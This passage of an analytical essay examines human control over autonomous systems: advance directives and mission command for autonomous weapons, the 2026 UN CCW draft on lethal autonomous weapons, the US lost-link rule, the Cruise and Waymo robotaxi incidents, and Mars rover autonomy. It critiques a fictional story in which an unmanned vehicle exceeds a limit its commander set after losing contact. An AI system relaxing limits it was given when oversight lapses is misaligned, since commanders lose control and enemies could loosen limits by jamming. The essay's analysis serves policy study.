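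The policy loop also includes many people. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control among designers, commanders and operators. Designers choose training data and build the display, commanders decide where and against what to use the weapon, and operators guide it and can sometimes stop it. On this account, the limits a commander sets can matter more than a last-minute intervention, and operators may have the least control. A commander doesn't need to understand the code, just as she doesn't need to understand the physics of a bullet, but somebody must tell her how and when the weapon fails. *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) argues that policymakers need a careful classification of the ways people can exercise control.

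### A signed directive

In 2023, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposed a way to bring these judgements together. Her chapter, also called *Meaningful Human Command*, starts from Asaro's demand that whoever approves lethal force be trained, informed and accountable, and have time to deliberate. She asks whether they could deliberate earlier. Training can speed up reflexes but not careful reasoning, so people should do that reasoning before the mission begins.

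Devitt models her proposal on the advance care directive, a document in which patients state which treatments they would want or refuse if they became unable to decide. A commander would use an *advance control directive* to set out what an autonomous system may and may not do while nobody can intervene. Devitt gives less controversial uses, such as robots that search a collapsed mine for survivors. She does not endorse autonomous weapons, but thinks anyone who considers one justified should have to write such a directive for it.

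The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and others. Devitt's suggested contents include:

- what the system can do and where it is vulnerable
- the terrain, weather and missions for which the directive is valid
- the commander's goals and the risks she accepts
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does
- what happens to a damaged machine
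- which records the system must keep for a later review

Before signing, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation at a speed people can follow. Devitt distinguishes three situations in which people cannot follow a system as it works. A cyber defence acts too fast, so the simulation would slow it down enough for people to work through each decision. An underwater vehicle on a long patrol is too slow, and anyone watching it would lose concentration, so the simulation would speed it up. A swarm does too many things in parallel, so its developers would break its behaviour into parts, run it many times against different risks and show people the varied results.

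Military simulators can already imitate some of the confusion of war. Devitt describes a tool that feeds inaccurate sensor readings into a war game and delays or corrupts messages. A commander could use a similar tool to see what her system does when its information is wrong. But a simulation includes only what its designers thought to put into it. If they left out bulldozers, the commander would not learn from rehearsals that the weapon attacks them.

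Devitt also wants commanders to consider what a system will fail to do. For example, an unmanned vessel on a secret mission might pass a stranded boat, and commanders would need to consider whether it should help if that would reveal its position. The geologists faced a similar problem when their robot drove around the injured walker. A directive would require the team to ask what the robot should do if it found a person in trouble, though it would not guarantee that someone thought of the walker.

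### A patient decides for herself

Devitt admits that the medical comparison is flawed. She considers the objection that a commander, unlike a patient, takes no personal risk by signing. She answers that the commander may face legal and moral responsibility for what follows, and may suffer lasting distress if the system does something terrible.

The more important difference remains, which is that a patient makes choices about her own body. If she refuses a feeding tube, her refusal is itself a reason for the doctors not to insert one. A commander's signature is not a comparable reason to attack, because the people her weapon may hit have not consented and she cannot waive their rights. An advance control directive therefore cannot make an attack permissible in the way that a patient's wishes can make it right to withhold treatment, and the attack has to be justified on other grounds.

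The directive can still show who authorised the attack, what she knew and which risks she accepted. In this respect it is closer to a hospital's standing order, in which a doctor authorises nurses to give a drug under certain conditions without asking her. The doctor decides for other people and answers for the order. But a nurse can stop and call the doctor if a patient looks unusually ill. A weapon without a link cannot call anyone, so its directive has to cover more cases or permit less.

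A second lesson from medicine also holds despite the flaw in the comparison. Devitt argues that a directive is valid only if the person who signed it was properly informed. A commander who was given only part of the facts has not fully chosen what her weapon may do, just as a misled patient has not really chosen her treatment. More of the responsibility should then fall on whoever withheld the facts, which gives designers and staff officers a reason to disclose what they know.

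Devitt reports that medical directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but she cites a wealth of evidence that they do not lead to the outcomes that matter. Patients and doctors find it very hard to foresee how an illness will develop, and the decisions change quickly as it does. She replies that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to a small set of actions and will not change their minds. But that consistency helps only while the plan still fits the circumstances. A machine may keep following the plan after circumstances change, whereas a doctor at the bedside can notice that it no longer fits.

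With a more detailed directive, the commander knows more clearly what she is authorising, but war tends to upset detailed plans. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues propose to address this problem by giving the machine a purpose instead of a detailed plan. Many Western armies use *mission command*, in which a commander tells her subordinates what to achieve, why, and within what limits, and leaves them to work out how. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) extends this to machines and proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". Devitt used the phrase first, but her version requires a directive with well-defined actions, while the 2026 version relies on the machine to interpret the commander's intent.

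Supporters of giving permission in advance say that, unlike constant supervision, it preserves the speed for which armies want autonomy and does not need a radio link that an enemy can attack. They also reject the idea that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible, because deploying them always involves a chain of human decisions. But, as with the tracing condition, such a chain does not show that anyone deserves blame.

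The chapter illustrates the idea with a fictional story. A commander under fire orders an unmanned ground vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. She chooses a partly concealed route from three options and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify her and recommend what to do. It slows down on dry ground so that dust doesn't give away its position, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

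Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is. The soldier needs surgery, and waiting at the tree would put him in danger. But the vehicle exceeded a limit its commander had set, and it did so because it had lost contact with her. The limits Wood and Devitt rely on have to hold when nobody can intervene. If a weapon relaxed its limits whenever its link failed, an enemy could loosen them by jamming the link, and the commander's approval might arrive after people were dead.

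The commander could have avoided the problem by giving a fuller order, for example that the vehicle could add up to 10% if it could not reach her but must never cross a certain road. She would then have decided in advance which limits the machine could relax to complete the mission and which it could not. A weapon would not be allowed to relax its area, time limit or permitted target types, and losing contact would be a reason for it to do less.

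The story is also weak evidence that machines can take part in mission command. In 2020, Robert Bunker gave mixed answers on whether machines could share an understanding of the mission, follow a commander's intent, carry out mission orders and show disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues now answer yes to all four, citing recent progress in AI and the story itself. But the vehicle in the story understands its commander because they wrote it that way. They accept that machines are not capable of mutual trust, and that researchers have not yet defined or measured a machine's "understanding".

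Under the proposal, a machine could also divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. The commander might then have stated a clear purpose without knowing which machine would act on it or how that machine would interpret its part. She may reasonably accept that uncertainty in a rescue to save a life, but in an attack she loses some of the knowledge that made advance limits a form of control.

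## What states have agreed about human control: the UN text of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts to draft the elements of an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems, without saying whether it would be a treaty. The group officially adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, but the chair had stopped the clock, and the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The report is not binding, but the United States, Russia and China did not block it, and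 neither did countries that want a treaty.

The group worked from a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), spells out what "context-appropriate human judgement and control" would involve. In the last week of talks the chair changed the phrase to "control and human judgment", and the word order mattered to several delegations.

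### Which weapons count

Under the December draft, a lethal autonomous weapon system is one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A further sentence in the draft includes systems whose target parameters were set beforehand by a person. The chair added it because some delegations feared that the word "identify" would narrow the definition, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains. The Harpy therefore falls within the definition, even though its crew programs the search area and the list of radar signals.

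Hours before the adoption, the chair made two more points, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. He said that a system should be judged by what it can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation, from a category within which the machine chooses. On that reading, a missile that can only chase the formation its crew picked is not an autonomous weapon, but a drone that can search a valley for any truck is one.

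### Five measures

The December draft calls human judgement and control necessary to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. It then lists measures that states "should" take:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics.
- Ensure that those responsible for using it can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can undertake alone.
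- Ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, for example by learning in the field.
- Ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The 2026 UN text includes most of Wood's advance limits. Its third measure also counts against weapons that keep learning after launch, which Wood excludes too. A weapon that relaxed its limits after losing contact, as the ambulance did in Hepworth and colleagues' story, would also breach the third measure.

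None of the measures sets a numerical limit. In the final week, a Red Cross delegate pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). There is a good reason to leave these out, since a weapon operating for six hours over open sea may endanger fewer civilians than one operating for ten minutes over a market town, and "context-appropriate" allows for the difference. But one army could set a limit of six hours and another a limit of six days for the same weapon in the same place, and both could claim to have followed the text.

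A separate, stricter clause prohibits using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires in the circumstances of use. A weapon that passes this test in an empty desert may fail it in a town. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the clause essential, but its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also describes the clause as reflecting the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. The clause's main contribution may be to make armies apply that ban to a weapon before they launch it.

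### Who answers, and with what evidence

Under the December draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines, remain responsible "for their decisions with regard to LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems), and states must ensure individual accountability through a chain of human command. States should also test the weapons in realistic simulations, train their users, and take steps against automation bias, which the US Army had largely failed to do with its Patriot crews.

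Responsibility for a decision is narrower than responsibility for all its consequences. If a commander chose the area carefully, using good information, and the weapon still killed a farmer, she would have to answer for her choice, but the draft does not make her guilty of his death. States would have to investigate the incident if it might have violated the law of war.

Investigators need evidence, but the December draft does not require traceability or mention predictability. The July 2026 draft did require the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC wanted states to keep that clause. In his speech presenting the final report a few days after its adoption (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), the chair described this part more modestly, as a requirement that people *can* understand the use and anticipated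 effects of the weapons in different circumstances. According to the United Nations, he had said on 3 September that the reason for such wording was that understanding itself is difficult to ensure.

That is close to the tracing condition, which requires somebody to be in a position to understand the system. It is weaker than what Wood and Devitt want, because a commander who could have learned about the bulldozer problem but never did would satisfy it.

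Traceability is also harder to achieve for some weapons than others. A loitering munition usually destroys its own log when it hits something. If it had no communications link, investigators have only what people recorded before launch, such as the software version, the target list, the search area and the intelligence behind them. An army that wants traceability has to keep those records outside the weapon.

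### Whether all the control can come before activation

In 2025 the chair asked delegations whether people must always exercise judgement and control while a system selects and engages targets. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* quotes him as asking whether they could instead do so more indirectly in some situations, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target".

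The December draft doesn't address his point, but people can carry out all five measures before launch. Even the measure on deactivation can be met in advance, because its "and/or" wording allows a weapon to have a self-destruct timer instead of an abort switch.

Statements in the last week also allowed for indirect human control. Canada held that control could be direct or indirect, and that people could exercise it before or during an attack. Israel listed system design, operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate as ways of exercising judgement. The Red Cross, which wants much stricter rules overall, agreed that the law of war does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. The law does require people to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack.

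One proposed edit would have gone further by requiring people to retain the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this contradicted the notion of autonomy and was impossible in practice. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Singapore's example fits interceptors, as the Patriot's record against missiles suggests, but not a weapon that searches for hours without a link to its crew while their information goes out of date.

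Bangladesh worried that the phrase "directly or indirectly" could make human involvement "merely remote or procedural". It also complained that phrases such as "can limit" turned essential safeguards into options. Canada said that it did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, which confirmed part of this fear. The Red Cross insisted that all the measures were required, even if the details varied.

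The dispute over word order was about the same question. Israel disliked "human judgment and control" because readers might take it to mean continuous human control of a system in operation. In the new order, "control and human judgment", "human" describes only "judgment". Portugal maintained that control must be inherently human. The United Kingdom replied that human mechanisms are only part of the controls an army needs, and that the essential point is that humans make the legal judgments. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the draft made clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control.

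Before delegates adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate said that references to control and human judgement should not be read "as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, and that they set no legal standard beyond existing law. The United Nations transcript records no objection, though delegates had to finish the report that evening. The statement is Türkiye's interpretation and not part of the report, but the December draft seems to contain nothing that contradicts its point about constant control.

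So it seems that the people who launch a weapon may exercise all their control before activating it, as long as they can foresee and limit what it will do until it stops. This falls short of the human decision for each attack that Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have demanded. The December draft would limit how many engagements a weapon can undertake alone, but that limit could be higher than one.

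### What the Red Cross and the campaigners miss

In August the ICRC asked for two additions, one of which was a ban on autonomous weapons that "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person can trigger. The phrase recalls the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, an older kind of weapon that nobody supervises after release. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not endanger wounded or surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also expects that police forces and criminals could end up with them.

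The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military *by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. If a weapon with no communications link is programmed to hit such buses, nobody can update it when the soldiers get off. A tank is still a military object hours later, so the restriction would help most where people cannot update the weapon, though it would not protect civilians near the target.

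In a separate advocacy paper, the ICRC generally favors prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricting the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants much the same. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the coalition's demand as a ban on weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control.

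The chair also deleted a paragraph on the making, stockpiling and transfer of weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, leaving the matter to later negotiations. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that already exist. Austria and Brazil regretted the decision. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down".

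The United States and Russia are among the states that oppose new binding rules. They argue that existing law suffices, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. After the adoption, Russia said it sees no convincing case for extra restrictions and believes autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. It regards human control as important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks by any weapon, but it has no agreed limit on how long or how far a machine may search alone. If each state sets its own limit, outsiders have little to judge that limit against.

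### Two more years

The expert group had recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse its elements and decide how the work should continue. The conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on rules. Their proposal failed, and the parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

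The expert group will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". According to A News, the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. That majority was not enough in a forum that requires every state's consent.

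### The American rule for a lost link

Since 2012, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "context-appropriate", and the department can rewrite the directive without approval from the states negotiating in Geneva. But the directive is more specific about lost communications than the December draft is.

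Its 2012 edition contains a rule for *semi-autonomous* weapons carried by unmanned platforms. These weapons engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. If communications degrade or fail, such a weapon must not select and engage anything that an authorised operator had not already selected. For example, if jamming cuts off a drone after its pilot has picked a truck, the drone may finish that attack but may not select and attack a second truck.

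The rule prevents a supervised weapon from becoming autonomous when an enemy jams its communications link. It does not cover weapons that were autonomous from the start, such as the Harpy. For those, the directive requires senior officials to give approval before development and again before fielding, though it exempts some uses, such as supervised defence against missile attacks. The January 2023 edition of the directive replaced the 2012 edition, so the wording of the lost-link rule is best checked there.

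Both kinds of weapon must also complete their engagements within the time their commander intended, or else break off or get further human input. The 2023 edition adds that the engagements must stay within the intended area. A weapon that has lost its link cannot get input, so breaking off is its only remaining option.

### What a weapon beyond recall would need

Under the December draft, then, an army may release a weapon that it cannot call back, but only if the weapon can end its own mission. Much depends on whether that mechanism works. Suppose an army launches 200 munitions whose timers each fail one time in a hundred, independently of one another. The chance that at least one keeps searching beyond its limit is

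*1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87*

A flying weapon eventually runs out of fuel, though it may come down with its explosive intact. A weapon that waits on the ground or the seabed may have enough power for months.

The CCW's parties dealt with a similar problem in 1996, when they tightened the convention's rules on anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from aircraft or artillery and added numerical limits. No more than 10% of the mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that after 120 days no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine. The December draft also mentions self-destruction and self-deactivation, but it sets no deadline or permitted failure rate and leaves both to the commander who sets the timer.

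## Driverless cars that cannot wait for a remote answer

A weapon that has lost its link can usually reduce the danger by breaking off its attack. A driverless car has no equally safe option when it needs human help and gets none in time. It may hit someone if it moves or block a fire engine if it stops. Both problems have occurred in San Francisco, the first in 2023 with a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise and the second in 2025 with cars from Alphabet's Waymo.

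Both companies employed *remote assistants*, people in an operations centre who can view a car's camera feeds and help when it encounters something difficult. The companies did not rely on a driver in the car or on someone steering it remotely.

### The car that pulled over

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossed 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal and stopped partway because of oncoming traffic. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet.

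Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the crash from the car's recordings, and published Exponent's report with another by the law firm Quinn Emanuel (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in the two reports. He advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible, because the company wanted to regain the trust of regulators and the public.

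| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, at the last moment when braking could still prevent contact |
| −0.25 | The car's software starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
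| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software detects a problem with a wheel and begins a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, with the woman underneath |

Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but says an alert driver would have noticed the impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

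The car moved because its software had her position wrong. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distances with lasers, could detect only her raised leg, so the software recorded a collision at the side of the car instead of the front. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the fallback for a side collision was to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop.

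One camera showed the woman's legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. It ended the manoeuvre only because her body was interfering with a wheel. Otherwise the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

### A deadline that Cruise created

The car stood still for about 0.05 seconds before moving again. Exponent puts a driver's reaction time at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds even for a hazard she expects, so no remote assistant could have reviewed the decision to move. The communication link worked, and the assistants, unlike the controllers of a Mars rover, could connect within seconds. Review was impossible because Cruise had designed the car to pull over without waiting for it, although nothing on the road required the car to move so soon.

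Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from a remote assistant before moving again. He also thinks a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging, and that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early.

Accounts differ on when the remote staff learned of the dragging. According to notes from interviews that Cruise held about a week later, one assistant saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could hear the bumps, while another saw the car already pulling over. Koopman concludes that the remote staff seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew that night, but both statements could be true because the remote assistants were contractors, not employees. The notes show that assistants saw the collision and the movement, but not that they realised the woman was under the car. Quinn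 Emanuel could not settle the matter because one of the two assistants declined an interview and the other did not reply.

The first message telling staff across Cruise that the car had moved with the woman beneath it came at 3.45 a.m., when a director worked this out from the remote centre's data. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had done so.

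### The cars that waited

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that the outage affected more than 130,000 customers and that Waymo's Bay Area fleet had more than 800 cars.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the blackout that Saturday. But the cars sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that they should go. These requests spiked during the blackout, the assistants fell behind, and cars sat at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. The 7,000 figure counts successful crossings, so it does not show how many cars stalled or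 for how long.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a blackout raises the number to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After a quarter of an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait

*300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 minutes*

The wait eventually stops growing, because stalled cars send no new requests, but by then they are blocking the streets. The time a reviewer needs to receive information must therefore include the wait until she is free to look at it. The assistants could have cleared the backlog faster by approving every request at a glance, but that would not have been a real review.

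Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks, and warns of the risk when robotaxis lose contact with their remote staff. Waymo blamed the backlog of requests to those staff. Both problems may have contributed, but they need different remedies, because hiring more remote staff does not help a car that cannot reach them.

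The delays also affected firefighters. At 5.46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports five such messages in three hours. Waymo suspended its service at 6 p.m., and at 8.24 p.m. Mawakana told Lurie that all the locations were clear. Stanford CIS, a centre that studies law and technology, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to move certain cars first, which is difficult if the company's procedures treat each car as a separate case.

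### How designers choose a fallback

Cruise ranked technical faults in five levels, and expected less of a car before it stopped if the fault left it less able to drive. At the first and mildest level, the car could work until the end of the day. At the second, it finished its trip and returned to base. At the third, it pulled over. At the fourth, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions, and at the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane.

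Engineers call the result a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman calls the name misleading because it means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash. A stopped car may still be in a dangerous place, and it may become unable to move again. Trock (2026) describes Waymo cars that ran out of power while idling in holiday gridlock and then blocked traffic for hours, in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*.

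Designers have to compare the risk of moving with the cost of waiting. In a simplified form, a car should move without an answer only if

*p × H < b × t*

Here *p* is the probability that moving will injure someone, *H* is how bad the injury would be, *b* is the harm the stationary car does each minute, and *t* is the number of minutes until a remote assistant answers.

Suppose a serious injury counts as 1,000 units of harm and blocking an ordinary street as 1 unit a minute. If a remote assistant's answer takes one minute, the car should move without waiting only if the chance of injuring someone is below one in a thousand. When a car has just hit an unidentified object, there is hardly enough evidence to put the chance that low. Cruise's collision software treated such objects as possible people, and Cruise's remote assistants connected within seconds, so the Cruise car should have waited.

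At a dark traffic signal, waiting for an answer can instead do more harm than moving. If an answer takes ten minutes and the car is holding up a fire engine, with each minute of delay doing perhaps 20 units of harm, then waiting does 200 units of harm. Moving is better even if the risk of injury is fairly high, and a careful crossing at walking speed should carry far less risk than that. The harm from asking for help is small when one car has a problem but large when hundreds have the same problem at once.

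The formula leaves out a good deal, including who bears each risk. A designer also has to estimate its values before release, and the car has to detect which situation it is in. But the formula shows why a single fixed rule, whether "always clear the road" or "always stop and ask", will sometimes do harm.

Past complaints can also influence the choice. Smart Cities Dive reports that Cruise had faced criticism over stranded cars since 2022, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may help explain why its car pulled over so quickly. Waymo said it had set up its confirmation checks during early deployment.

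### Near and distant reasons

The delay in getting a remote answer matters less if the car already responds to what people would want it to do. The tracking condition requires this responsiveness, and in 2019 Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worked out what it would mean for cars. They start from the fact that one movement can have several reasons. A driver turns right because she intends to take this corner, because she plans to go home, and because traffic law lets her turn here.

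They place these reasons on a scale by how closely each influences what the car does. Her present intention to turn is the nearest, her plan is further away, and laws and social norms are further still. Calvert (2025) explains in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that distant reasons describe why a system adopts a strategy, while near reasons describe how it carries the strategy out.

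A car can respond well to one kind of reason and badly to the other. In 2016 a driver died when his Tesla, with Autopilot switched on, hit a lorry. The car would have slowed down if he had pressed the brake, so it responded to his near reasons. But it responded badly to his plan to arrive safely, because it neither detected the lorry nor stopped by itself when he failed to respond to its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control, if it makes the car respond better to their plans and to society's rules.

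When there is no driver, nobody in the car intends to steer or brake at that moment. A passenger still plans to reach her destination, but the Cruise car had no passenger. The remaining reasons come from the company's policies, the designers' choices, traffic law and social norms. Calvert counts designers, regulators and society among those who can exert control from a distance. A remote assistant can supply an immediate reason, such as "stay where you are", but only if she is connected in time.

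The designers of the car in the Cruise crash had provided for a relevant distant reason, which was that a car should stay where it is after hitting a person head-on. But they made this depend on where the software thought the person was, and sensors may be unable to determine that in a collision. A rule to stay put after any collision with something that might be a person would not have required the pedestrian's position or the map.

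Waymo's cars had a rule for unlit traffic signals, and the rule followed traffic law. But the car waiting on Grant Avenue did not move to let a fire engine through, despite the duty to do so. Someone outside the car had to supply an immediate reason to move, which passed from the emergency crews to the mayor, then to Waymo's chief executive, and then to her staff.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple rule that a car should follow a near reason unless it clashes with a more distant one, such as a traffic law. They accept that designers could choose other rules. The rule does not help when two distant reasons conflict, such as keeping the road clear and not moving near an injured person. The scale measures how far a reason is from the car's behaviour, not how much it matters, so people still have to decide beforehand which norm comes first.

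### Who answered for the harm

The San Francisco police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault for the 2023 crash and also cited the injured woman for a traffic violation. Cruise was held accountable mainly by its regulators. On 24 October 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of failing to disclose that its car had dragged the woman when they met the morning after the crash.

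According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials that day. In the meetings, Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video, in several cases over a poor internet connection, and waited for questions without mentioning the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that they meant to mislead anyone, but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

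Cruise recalled 950 cars. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned and nine executives lost their jobs. By then the US Department of Justice, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the transport regulators were investigating. Cruise later stopped operating altogether.

Koopman believes Cruise had to shut down its service mainly because it was not open about the crash, more than because of the crash itself. That made Cruise accountable for its explanation of the crash, but less clearly for its fallback rule. Both commissioned reports excluded Cruise's safety engineering practices, so neither tried to establish who had approved the rule and on what evidence.

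Waymo explained the delays within three days of the blackout. It had told its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to their depots in waves, and by 5 January 2026 it was rolling out an update to give them more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. Such an update could help a car recognise when hundreds of others are sending the same request to remote staff.

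*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reported that the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission said they were looking into the incident. The DMV was also drafting rules for remote drivers. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. Koopman wanted regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake is a harder test than the blackout because it could cut the mobile network, block roads and leave injured people lying in them. A car might then have to choose between moving and waiting with no prospect of a remote answer.

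Regulators can also limit where the cars drive. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways in November 2026 because of an "imminent hazard". The order followed encounters with construction zones and was unrelated to the blackout. It constrained the cars in advance, as a commander can constrain a weapon, but it came from a public authority and applied to a whole fleet.

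## Mars rovers: driving and choosing targets between contacts with Earth

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on how far apart they are, so nobody can answer a rover within seconds, as a driverless car's remote assistants sometimes can.

Suppose a rover sends back a picture of the ground ahead without stopping. It drives at 120 metres an hour, the top speed that The Robot Report gives for NASA's Perseverance rover. The picture takes 20 minutes to reach Earth, someone judges it instantly, and her command takes another 20 minutes to arrive. By then the rover has covered

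*120 metres an hour × 40/60 of an hour = 80 metres*

If there was a ledge 30 metres ahead, the command comes too late.

In practice the wait is much longer, because a rover usually has only a few contacts with Earth a day. It generally has to stand still during these contacts, and people then need time to study the data and write new commands. *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars* reports that human guidance can take a full Martian day or longer to arrive. A Martian day, or *sol*, is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day.

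A parked rover blocks nobody, unlike a robotaxi at a junction, so it can usually stop and wait safely. NASA could therefore let a rover drive only over ground that people have already examined, but that would be slow. The older Curiosity rover's navigation cameras limit such planning to about 50 metres, according to *The Mars 2020 Engineering Cameras and Microphone on the Perseverance Rover*. At 50 metres a sol, a 5-kilometre journey would take 100 sols, and Perseverance once drove that far in 31. People are too far away to supervise a rover while it moves, but they still decide how far it may drive between reviews.

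### A planning day

*Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes that journey, which took the rover to an ancient river delta in March and April 2022. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operates Perseverance for NASA. Weeks before the journey, a few of JPL's *rover planners*, who write the driving commands, worked with scientists to choose a route from satellite images. They preferred a 4.8-kilometre detour to a 2.4-kilometre direct route through sand ripples and rocky outcrops, where they expected the rover to cover less than 50 metres on many sols.

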